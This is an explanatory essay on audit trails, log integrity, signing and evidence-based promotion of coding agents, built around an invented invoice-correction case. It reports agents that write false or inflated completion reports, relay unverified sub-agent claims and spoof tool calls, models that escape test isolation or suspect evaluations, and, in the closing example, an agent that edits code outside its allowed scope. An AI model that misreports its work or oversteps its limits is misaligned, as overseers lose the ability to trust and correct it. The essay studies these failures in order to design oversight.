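The finance manager has found 20 invoices that the company should never have corrected, and somebody now has to work out how they got onto the approved list, hours after the agent's session ended. An audit trail is a record from which people who weren't there can reconstruct what happened. For a coding agent, it must record who asked for the work, which agent and model version did it, which permission the agent used, what it acted on, who approved the work, and what resulted.

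A record of the invoice correction might look like this (the names are invented):

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Ruth Keller, developer, task 2081, 08:40 |
| Which agent and model | Invoice agent, session 5f20; model requested: M5; model that ran: M5, version of 14 October |
| Under which permission | Invoice-correction rule, version 3; credential to read a copy of the invoice table for one hour; no write access to live data |
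| What it read | Invoice numbers, amounts, tax and payment status; the finance team's rounding rule |
| On what | Tax column of 375 unpaid invoices in the live table; list fingerprint 9c41 |
| Who approved | Tomas Lind, developer: the correction program, 09:50. Dana Osei, finance manager: the list, the expected total of +$1.05 and the way to undo the change, 10:15 |
| What ran | Correction program, commit 7e2b: 10 invoices at 10:30, 365 at 11:10 |
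| What resulted | 375 rows changed; total tax up $1.05, which a separate query confirmed; old and new values in file C-118 |
| Later events | 15:40: program restored 18 invoices with Dana Osei's approval; an accountant corrected 2 by hand |

The agent read no customer contracts, so its list couldn't show which customers had agreed to rounding on each line. The finance manager approved the amounts without that information, which the company can add as a column next time. The afternoon's repair is recorded as a new entry, leaving the morning's entries unchanged. If someone had instead edited the result to 355 changed invoices, the record would match the database but hide the mistaken approval.

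*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log more than this, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Developers can easily log what an agent read, but establishing why it acted is hard, as it was after the PocketOS deletion.

### How the record grows

DoW's *AI Autonomy Implementation Guide* calls for more logging as agents do more. For assistive tools, a team needs to be able to capture the tool's interactions and outputs. For delegated agents, it has to log every action and the human request behind it, and for several coordinated agents, it has to log all their interactions. Likewise, each of the four stages adds to the log entries required by the stages before it.

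| Stage | New entries | What writes them | What the company can't do without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Developer's name on the commit; optionally, the tool and the request | The developer | Find the code to recheck if a tool turns out to give bad advice |
| Isolated work | Agent's identity, model version, task, commands and results; the reviewer's decision | The program that runs the agent; the code-hosting server | Separate the agent's work from the developer's |
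| Controlled automation | Trigger, version of the rule and who approved it, result of each check, links between agents | The automation platform; the code-hosting server | Trace an unattended merge back to a person's decision |
| Narrow production tasks | Credential issued, exact target, approved values, values before and after, way to undo the change | The program that makes the change; the database | Establish what changed, or restore it |

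### A separate identity for the agent

When an agent uses a developer's login, its commits are recorded under the developer's name, even those made while the developer was asleep. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery*, a handbook chapter for technology managers, calls such a history "technically accurate and functionally misleading". The agent also gets every permission the developer has. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions, search for everything it did, and suspend it without locking the developer out.

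Each agent action must still be traceable to a person. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry identifies the actor as an agent and lists the user who started the work. If the action came from an agent session, the entry also includes the session number. Companies can filter the log for agent activity over the past 180 days, so a company that is audited yearly should keep its own copy.

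A name on a commit is weak evidence, because anyone can type any name into the author field. In safnet's *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer copied the Copilot agent's details from a real commit to make a fake one that looked like the agent's work. The fake lacked GitHub's "Verified" badge, but so did the agent's genuine commits, because the agent couldn't sign them at the time. To accept the agent's pull request, the developer had to switch off the repository's rule requiring signatures. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the agent now signs its commits, so a repository can require signatures and still accept its work. Each of the agent's commits also links to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

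### Marking AI authorship

Linux kernel developers have argued over how much a commit should record about AI use, but they agree that agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the tag because only a person can legally certify this.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the details gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. In reply, Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled that the details were meant to help developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against a model over copyright or if a model proved prone to a certain security fault.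 He couldn't say whether they would ever prove useful for either purpose.

Jeff Layton then proposed dropping the tag, partly because not everyone used it. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) quotes Layton's message and objects that the tag was already useful for many patches. By November 2026 the page no longer had a section on attribution, although Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about where their content came from.

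Corbet's reasons are stronger inside a company, where recording the model takes almost no effort. The company chooses its agents, so its platform can log the model version automatically, and the commit needs only a short mark and a link. A public project depends on contributors to add the mark themselves, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a contributor worked without AI, even though a mark is good evidence that AI helped.

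### Linking sub-agents to the original request

Coding agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to find every place where the code calculates tax, and that sub-agent starts another to run the tests. If the second sub-agent deletes a test file, the log may show only an unfamiliar session number.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with a field for the session that started each run, so that an investigator can trace a run back to the developer's request. The field is optional, but if one sub-agent leaves it empty, the investigator can't trace the run past that point, so a company that allows sub-agents should make it mandatory. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, and they describe a design without reporting results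 from its use.

Under DoW's playbook, each action's log entry should include the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction, and the tool or resource used. Keeping the text of the instruction also helps to locate faults. If one sub-agent deleted a test because another had told it to "remove any test that fails", the company should look for the fault in the agent that gave the instruction.

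False claims can be passed along the same chain. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Most agents finish with a short report of what they did. The model writes this report, so the only independent record is the log, which the program running the agent's commands writes as each one happens.

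*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The paper's published error rates for its detection tool imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported.

Much of the work behind such claims was real. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet. With a report like that, the invoice company would believe its rounding fix was live while customers still received wrong invoices.

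Reports also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are presumably harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But someone who reads only the report can't tell whether the missing actions include a deletion. In these sessions, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

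An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. Nine of the agents' reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that it is sensible to act on an admission at once and to check a claim of success against the log.

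AI can help with that check, but the results are mixed. The tool built by Yang and colleagues, which compares each claim with the log, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. In a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a different model did much worse, accepting 37 of the 63 claims that a person had judged unsupported.

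Summarising the log with AI can make the agent's work hard to trace again. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project where AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. Summaries help an investigator find the right place in a log, but the investigator still needs to read the log itself.

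### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can damage it without intending to deceive, for example by deleting old files to free disk space. The safest arrangement is to send each entry to a separate system as soon as it is created, using a credential that can add entries but not change or remove them. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes such a stream, which sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a collector the company chooses. GitHub shortens any message over its one-megabyte limit and marks it as truncated, so very long outputs may be incomplete.

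The program that writes the entry also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests, and an independent review found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, according to Kainan and Hershman. If an agent's text can imitate a tool call, a transcript doesn't prove the call took place. For the invoice correction, the best evidence is the database's own log of changed rows, which the agent can't access.

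Detailed logs can expose private information because they copy whatever the agent read. A log of the invoice job could contain customers' names and invoice amounts, so the company should remove personal details it doesn't need and limit who can read the rest.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if one character of the document has changed. In-toto is a standard format for signed statements about how people and machines produced a piece of software. SLSA, a security specification, uses the format for provenance, a record of where a program came from and how it was built.

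For the rounding fix, it would work like this:

1. The build platform takes the merged commit and turns it into an installable program.
2. It computes the program's fingerprint and writes a statement that a program with this fingerprint came from this commit, through this build procedure.
3. It signs the statement with a key that neither the agent nor the build steps can reach.
4. Before deployment, a checker recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature, and compares the repository and build platform with the ones the company expects.

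If everything matches, the company knows that the key holder signed the statement and that neither the statement nor the program has changed since. It still doesn't know whether 67 cents is the right tax or whether the reviewer read the code. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature doesn't show that the claims are true or that the statement includes every relevant fact.

Kainan and Hershman propose signing a similar statement for each commit an agent produces. It would contain fingerprints of the session logs and name the models and tools, an accountable owner and, optionally, the reviewers. In their example, the same person is both owner and reviewer. The signature would still be valid, so a company that wants two people involved needs a separate rule to check that the owner and reviewer are different.

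In May 2026, attackers used an unprotected signing credential to publish 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of programming tools, as SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains. They opened a pull request that ran their code inside TanStack's repository and planted more code in a file cache that the release process later reused. When that process ran, the planted code took the credential from memory and published the packages.

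The signatures were valid, and the statements named the correct repository and release procedure. On a build platform that met SLSA's stricter Level 3, separate builds couldn't have shared the poisoned files, and the build steps couldn't have reached the credential. A simpler safeguard could also have exposed the attack within minutes. Both release runs failed but still produced packages, and an alert could have flagged that combination.

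Signing doesn't stop someone from hiding a session by deleting its log and signed statement together. Kainan and Hershman address this by refusing deployment when the record is missing or fails verification, so deleting it before release blocks the change. For changes already live, the company needs a second copy of the record stored elsewhere.

### Who answers for a mistake

DoW's playbook holds the approving reviewer accountable. The department's binding rule, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026), is broader. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and makes developers and development teams "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI generates or modifies. Linux puts full responsibility on the person who submits the change. In the scientific software project described in *Bridging the Gap*, the contributor is responsible for the content,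 and an independent reviewer decides what happens to it.

The argument for holding the reviewer accountable is that the reviewer is the last person who can stop the change. Naming one person also prevents responsibility from being spread so widely that nobody is held to account. The objection is that when agents open more pull requests than the team has time to review, the rule blames reviewers for missing problems they couldn't have caught, while management benefits from the extra output.

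The playbook itself warns that human review is "compliance theater, not assurance" when reviewers can't keep pace, and it tells teams to monitor how much AI output each reviewer faces. But it doesn't make anyone accountable when reviewers are overloaded.

The objection seems right to me as a criticism of any rule that stops at the reviewer.

A reviewer can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if they have enough time to make it and the authority to refuse. The developer who requests the work should be accountable for the task description and the credentials the agent receives. Whoever approves an automatic merge rule should be accountable for the changes that merge under it, and the manager who sets the volume of work should be accountable for whether anyone has time to review it.

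The audit trail can support this division by recording how many changes each reviewer approves each day. If someone approved 60 pull requests on the day a faulty one got through, that number is evidence of a problem with the schedule as much as with the reviewer. In the invoice case, Dana Osei is accountable for approving the list, but the record also shows that nobody had told the agent to check the contracts.

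### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

The instruction covers most DoW software but exempts early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. DoW treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. Developers may give non-public code to an AI service only if the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems, and designated authorities must be able to audit its use.

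The instruction doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every AI-generated change, so it appears to allow automatic merging of low-risk ones. The playbook's guidance on such merges is more cautious.

Teams must keep a list of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, along with verifiable evidence of how they built it. The section on AI doesn't call for records of each session's prompts or commands, so a team could meet the model-record requirement and still be unable to find out which session produced a faulty line. The playbook fills that gap by requiring an audit trail of all actions by delegated agents.

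### Separation of duties in outside audits

The two-person rule for code is one form of separation of duties, which also applies to other risky changes. Companies that run software for others often have to demonstrate separation of duties in a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant's examination of their security controls. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* lists the SOC 2 criteria that matter most for agents: CC8.1 on managing changes, CC7.2 on monitoring, and CC6.1 and CC6.3 on access. It predicts that auditors will ask who requested an agent's change, what the agent accessed and who approved the result.

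An auditor might pick the invoice correction from a year's changes and ask for evidence. The record shows that Ruth Keller requested it, Tomas Lind reviewed the program and Dana Osei approved the amounts. If the agent had used Lind's login, he would appear to have reviewed his own work. Giving the agent a separate account avoids that, but a check that counts accounts instead of people could still count the agent as a second person.

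At the highest level of SLSA's source track, an AI review can't supply either of the two required approvals. SLSA (2025) added this track, which covers how teams write and review source code, in version 1.2, released in November 2025. Two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch at that level, and SLSA's *Requirements for producing source* defines a trusted person as a human. Any edit made after the review must also be reviewed, which matters when an agent keeps pushing fixes in response to comments.

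SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, if no one can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A coding agent that takes instructions from a single developer doesn't fit that description well. The agent that makes the invoice company's weekly dependency updates fits better, as long as changing its instructions takes two people.

Other rules apply only in particular cases. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to identify users and track access to card data, so an agent that can reach that data also needs its own identity. The EU AI Act doesn't treat coding agents as high-risk by default. It requires high-risk systems to log their own events, so a company that uses an agent to build a medical AI product can't meet that requirement by keeping the agent's session logs.

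## Evidence for moving an agent up or down a stage

An audit trail also shows how an agent has performed over months. Suppose the invoice company's agent fixes about ten small faults, such as a broken filter or a wrong column heading, in internal reports each week. The agent works on branches, and a developer reviews and merges each fix. After 300 fixes, nobody has found a harmful one, so a manager suggests merging these fixes automatically. That would promote the agent from isolated work to controlled automation for this class of task.

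The manager is relying on the usual argument for earned autonomy:

1. The agent has done well at its current stage.
2. Its record there predicts how it will do at the next stage.
3. The mistakes it still makes at the next stage will be tolerable.
4. The team may therefore promote it.

Companies extend trust to new employees in much the same way, and Meta does so with agents by requiring a 60-day record before changes from a stored prompt can merge without review. The argument works if its premises are true, but a clean record alone doesn't show that they are.

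### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent does something harmful in a share p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after a clean record is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since such a record would be less likely at any higher rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

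After 300 fixes with no harmful action, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%, which at ten fixes a week is one harmful fix every ten weeks. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless fixes, or 58 years at the same pace. If one fix is harmful, the team would need about 470 fixes, rather than 300, to rule out a rate above 1%.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three cycles of work before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with a low error rate and no critical errors. If each cycle contains ten tasks, eight cycles without harm are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate as high as 3.7%. That rate may be acceptable for fixes to reports, but not for work on a live database.

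A team can also overestimate an agent's safety by restarting the count after every failure. An agent that causes harm in 1% of tasks has only a 5% chance of completing a given set of 300 without causing harm. But if the team keeps testing until the agent completes 300 tasks in a row without causing harm, the agent will eventually pass, after about 1,900 tasks on average. The team should decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow.

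The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful action. If they notice only half, 300 tasks without a known problem are compatible with a harm rate of 2%. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) warns that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. It recommends seeded checks, in which someone plants known faults to see how many the reviewers catch.

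Their own scheme promotes an agent separately for each skill, when few of its outputs need correction, the correction rate has fallen, and a person approves. Taken literally, their formula would never promote a flawless agent, because the correction rate must be lower than it was three periods earlier, and a rate that is already zero can't fall. They tested the quality of an AI's written answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but didn't test promoting an agent.

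The manager's count of zero harmful fixes also covers only those that got past both the tests and the reviewer, but automatic merging removes the reviewer. If reviewers had sent back 30 of the 300 fixes for faults the tests missed, those 30 would have merged under the new arrangement. The team therefore has to count every fault that passed the automated checks, including those a reviewer caught.

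Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object that test results and task histories often come from the same agent session that would gain permissions from them. They want at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

### When the record stops applying

The 1% bound applies to one model, with one set of tools and checks, doing one kind of work. If the provider replaces the model, the bound no longer applies, because all 300 fixes came from the old one. Upgrades usually help. For example, the newest Claude models misused what they found outside a sandbox far less often than an older one did. But a stronger model can do worse in a particular role, as Opus 5.5 did when Yang and colleagues made it Claude Code's permission checker.

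The team can recover some of the lost evidence by giving the new model the old report faults on disposable machines and comparing its fixes with the ones developers accepted. This takes days instead of months. Repeating past work on live systems is much harder, because the team would have to recreate the state those systems were in at the time.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an earlier permission out of date:

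| What changes | Example | Why the old record may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model | A different system now chooses the actions |
| Tools or credentials | The agent gets network access | The same task can now have new effects |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent | Nobody has evaluated the sub-agent |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from testing to deployment | Mistakes can now reach customers |
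| Trusted text | A stranger's comment ends up in the agent's saved notes | Hostile instructions can affect later tasks |
| Safeguards | Someone weakens a test or the sandbox | The good results may have depended on it |

Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission should list in advance the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change suspends it, even if nothing has gone wrong. Cancelling permissions after every change would be too strict, because an agent that saves notes changes after almost every task. A move from testing to deployment is also a change, but it is easy to miss because the agent itself stays the same.

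An agent's record counts for less when it moves to a new class of task. Writing code well is poor evidence that an agent can handle live data. When an agent fixes the code for a report, tests can expose many mistakes within minutes, and a developer can discard the branch. Correcting stored invoices requires knowing which customers have paid and what their contracts say. The agent calculated the tax correctly on all 412 invoices it found, but the company still shouldn't have corrected 20 of them.

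The coding record has some value here because it shows whether the agent stays within its instructions and writes reliable programs. But the team also needs evidence from work that resembles the new task but carries less risk. The agent could prepare lists of corrections that an accountant checks against an independent calculation, or run its program on a restored backup. Success at this work would be better evidence than another 300 report fixes.

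### What a mistake would cost

Knowing the harm rate accurately isn't enough to decide whether the harm is tolerable. Suppose reviewing a report fix takes 15 minutes and repairing the damage from a harmful one takes five hours. Automatic merging then saves time as long as fewer than 5% of fixes are harmful. By the 3/n rule, 60 clean fixes are enough to support a rate below 5%, provided reviewers notice every fault.

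Phoenix says that models are ready for more autonomy than most codebases can safely grant them. If that is true of the report code's agent, waiting for 300 clean fixes instead of 60 wastes 240 reviews, or 60 hours of developers' time. This is a good reason to base the required number on how much harm a mistake would do instead of picking a large round number.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for stored invoices. Suppose approving a correction takes half an hour, but a bad run could damage the whole table and take 5,000 hours to repair. Dropping the approval would save time only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs went wrong. Showing that would take about 30,000 clean runs, or 2,500 years at one run a month. The approval takes six hours a year, so the company should keep it and use row limits and saved values to reduce the possible damage. Counting only working hours also leaves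 out harms such as a leaked password or a lost customer, which are further reasons for caution.

Zhang and Zhang therefore allow an agent only the effects that the user has authorised (set B) and the evidence supports (set P), which is P ∩ B. Good performance can expand P but never B, so B is a fixed limit. For the invoice company, B could include merging report fixes but not changing live invoices, and 3,000 clean report fixes wouldn't alter that.

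Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay below the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do. They haven't measured how the scheme works in practice, and its assumptions are demanding. Someone also has to choose the ceiling. The decision to raise it may well draw on the agent's record, but a named person makes that decision and can consider the worst case as well as the average.

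### Soei: evidence for each level

*Soei*, published in October 2026 by two authors at Intel, ties five levels of autonomy to specific evidence. At L0 the agent only suggests code and needs no evidence. At L1 it can edit files, and the record must show which edits succeeded and how often the agent handed back unchecked work. At L2 it no longer needs approval for each step, but every claim of completion must be backed by a check or carry a warning. L3 covers several agents that build on each other's work, and L4 covers unattended merging and deployment.

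The proposal defines eight metrics for these decisions:

| Metric | What it measures | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified hand-back rate | Share of code-changing episodes with no independent check after the last edit | 23.4% (estimate) |
| Claim precision | Share of tasks the agent marked complete that had a check after the edits | 42.2% |
| Verified completion rate | Share of tasks that pass an independent test of correctness | Not measured |
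| Phantom rate | Share of requested edits that never succeeded but could appear in a log as done | 1.1% |
| Lineage coverage | Share of session pairs, one building on the other's files, that the record can trace | 24 of 24 |
| Secret leak rate | Passwords and tokens in stored or exported records | Matches in 1,326 raw log records, none in Soei's own record |
| Time to awareness | How long a supervisor needs to find out what is done and checked | Not measured |
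| Replay determinism | Whether processing the same record twice gives the same result | Yes |

An episode runs from one human prompt to the next. The target for L3 is a claim precision of at least 95%, more than double the pilot's result. An agent would lose its level automatically if a metric passed its limit in live work or on repeated test tasks, for example after a model upgrade.

The pilot tested only the recording system, on 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. The levels, targets and automatic demotions are proposals. No agent moved up or down a level, so the pilot can't show whether an agent that meets the L3 targets causes less harm than one that doesn't.

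The pilot also shows how much a metric can depend on its definition. The first version of the software classed 42.1% of code-changing episodes as unverified, because it didn't recognise some quick checks, such as loading a changed module to see whether it runs. The fourth version gave 25.1% for the same sessions. One author then checked 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" labels were correct. Adjusting for these errors gave an estimate of 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 36%. If the limit had been 30%, the same work would have failed under the first version and passed under the fourth.

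Claim precision has a more serious problem because the prototype detects that a check ran, but not whether it passed. An agent whose tests all failed could still score 100%. The authors put fixing this first on their list of improvements. The perfect score for lineage coverage is also weak evidence, because the same tracing method identified the 24 pairs. According to their roadmap, the prototype can support only L1 so far.

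### Permissions that follow current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) describes a system that recalculates an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. A person first sets an upper limit on those permissions. Evidence counts only if it is valid (authentic and current) and applicable (gathered under conditions that still hold). This evidence supports claims about the agent, and a written policy turns those claims into permissions within the limit.

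After a model upgrade, the 300 report fixes remain a valid record of the old model, but they are no longer applicable to the agent now doing the work. Any permission that depended on them lapses unless other evidence supports it.

Changing an agent's permissions also invalidates approvals that are already waiting. Each change increases a version number, and every approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. If the number has since changed, a gateway rejects the action. The gateway would therefore block a report fix that was approved a minute before the agent's demotion but had not yet merged.

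The author built a prototype into an open-source trading program with a simulated broker and ran six scenarios:

- The system refused actions that nobody had authorised.
- Replacing the model reduced the agent's permissions.
- When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. Both permissions returned when conditions became normal again.
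- Given the same evidence, a cautious policy set a limit of $1,000 without live trading, while a more tolerant one set $5,000 and kept it.
- Changing the theme of a dashboard affected nothing.
- An order approved before a cut in permissions never reached the broker.

The software worked as designed in every scenario, though the author chose the test conditions and wrote the rules. The scenarios show that the software follows its policy, but not that the policy gives an agent the right permissions or prevents losses. They also test only how an agent loses and regains permissions, not gradual promotion from a low starting point.

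For promotion, the paper recommends judging each permission separately instead of giving the agent one trust score. A trading agent might qualify to place small orders in a few widely traded shares but not to borrow money. Simulated trading can't show how a real order would affect prices. The invoice agent's tests have a similar gap, since made-up invoices come without customers' contracts.

The system can react only to changes it detects, so if a provider replaces a model unannounced and nobody logs the new version, the old permissions stay in force. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

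### Whether the agent or its surroundings earn the promotion

Phoenix argues, perhaps rightly, that the agent's record matters less than the checks around it. If so, the 300 clean fixes may be better evidence about the company's tests than about its agent.

*The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, by Richard Pack of the software company Salesforce, also treats trust as something the whole system earns. Pack describes nine stages that developers go through. They start out excited about the tool, turn more and more problems into code, and accumulate their own instructions and scripts. In the fourth stage they discover how unreliable the results are. They then standardise their tools, run teams of agents, manage several such teams at once, and set work to start on a schedule or in response to events.

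At the ninth stage, "trusted automation and autonomy", an agent carries a task through to the end and a person reviews the result before it is merged. At every stage, Pack wants the agent to supply proof of work, such as test results and steps to reproduce any failure, and a separate person or program to challenge it.

Phoenix draws on personal experience, and Pack draws on both personal experience and conversations with nearly a hundred developers. Neither tested whether teams with better checks can promote agents more safely. But the claim is plausible, because better checks stop more faults and a quick rollback limits the damage from the rest. A team with weak tests would do better to improve them than to collect another 300 fixes.

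Checks and rollback can't entirely replace the record, though. Tests in the repository would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and rollback can't help until somebody notices the fault. The team also needs a record to find out whether its checks catch the kinds of mistakes this agent makes.

### When to demote

The published schemes make demotion faster than promotion. Under *HAIF*, an agent loses its tier immediately after a critical error, or when its error rate exceeds the limit in two consecutive cycles. Any team member can also demote it without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that run large computer networks, automatically demotes an agent that fails too often in one category of incident, but only for that category, and frequent human overrides trigger a review.

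Fast demotion makes sense because a missed demotion can do much more harm than the extra reviews an unnecessary one requires. But if every trivial fault triggers a demotion, an agent may move repeatedly between stages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that a waiting period before permissions return reduces this.

*HAIF* also demotes an agent when people no longer have enough time to check its work. But demoting a coding agent from automatic merging adds reviews. Reviewing the ten report fixes each week would take another two and a half hours from a team that is already short of time. The agent's output has to fall too, or the reviewers will start skimming.

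After a model upgrade, it is safer to suspend automatic merging immediately, because waiting for errors is too slow. If 10% of the new model's report fixes are harmful, ten merges a week will include about one harmful fix. A developer who checks two of the ten at random and notices 60% of the faults in those will find a harmful fix about once every eight weeks, though staff might complain sooner.

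### A rule for the invoice team

The team could write the following rule for fixes to internal reports:

| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | The agent can earn automatic merging for report code only. No record gives it access to tax, login or payment code, or write access to live data. |
| Trial | The agent makes 100 fixes that pass every automated check. Developers still review them all. One harmful fault, or one attempt to change anything else, ends the trial. |
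| Check on reviewers | A developer mixes in 20 more fixes with planted faults and withdraws them before anyone can merge them. Reviewers must catch at least 12. |
| Attempts | At most two for each model version |
| Promotion | Two people who didn't set up the agent read the results and sign. |
| After promotion | At most ten fixes merge each week, and a developer reviews two of them at random. |
| Immediate demotion | A harmful merge, an attempt to go beyond report code, or a gap in the log. Any developer can also demote the agent. |
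| Suspension | A new model, tool or credential, changed instructions, or a weaker check sends the agent back to isolated work. |
| Return | The team finds the cause, and the agent passes a new trial. Old report faults can supply up to half of the 100 fixes. |

The requirement of 100 clean fixes is based on the consequences of a mistake. Automatic merging is worthwhile if fewer than 5% of fixes are harmful. If reviewers noticed every fault, 60 clean fixes would be enough to show this, but if they notice only 60% of faults, the team needs 100. Planting 20 faults gives only a rough estimate of the share reviewers notice, and allowing a second attempt raises the chance that an agent with a 5% harm rate passes from about 5% to about 10%. Both risks seem acceptable for reports that only staff read, but would not be for customers' invoices.

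Suppose the agent passes and its fixes merge automatically for two months. The provider then replaces the model, so the agent goes back to isolated work and starts a new trial. On its 23rd fix, it has to find out why a sales report is a few cents off. It traces the difference to a rounding function that the invoices also use, and changes the function. The report now adds up, and the report's tests pass.

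The server wouldn't have merged this change automatically, because the function isn't part of the report code, but the attempt still ends the trial. The reviewer rejects the change, which would have altered customers' bills, and corrects the calculation in the report instead. None of the old model's 100 trial fixes had involved code that the reports share with the invoices, so that record couldn't have shown how either model would handle such code.
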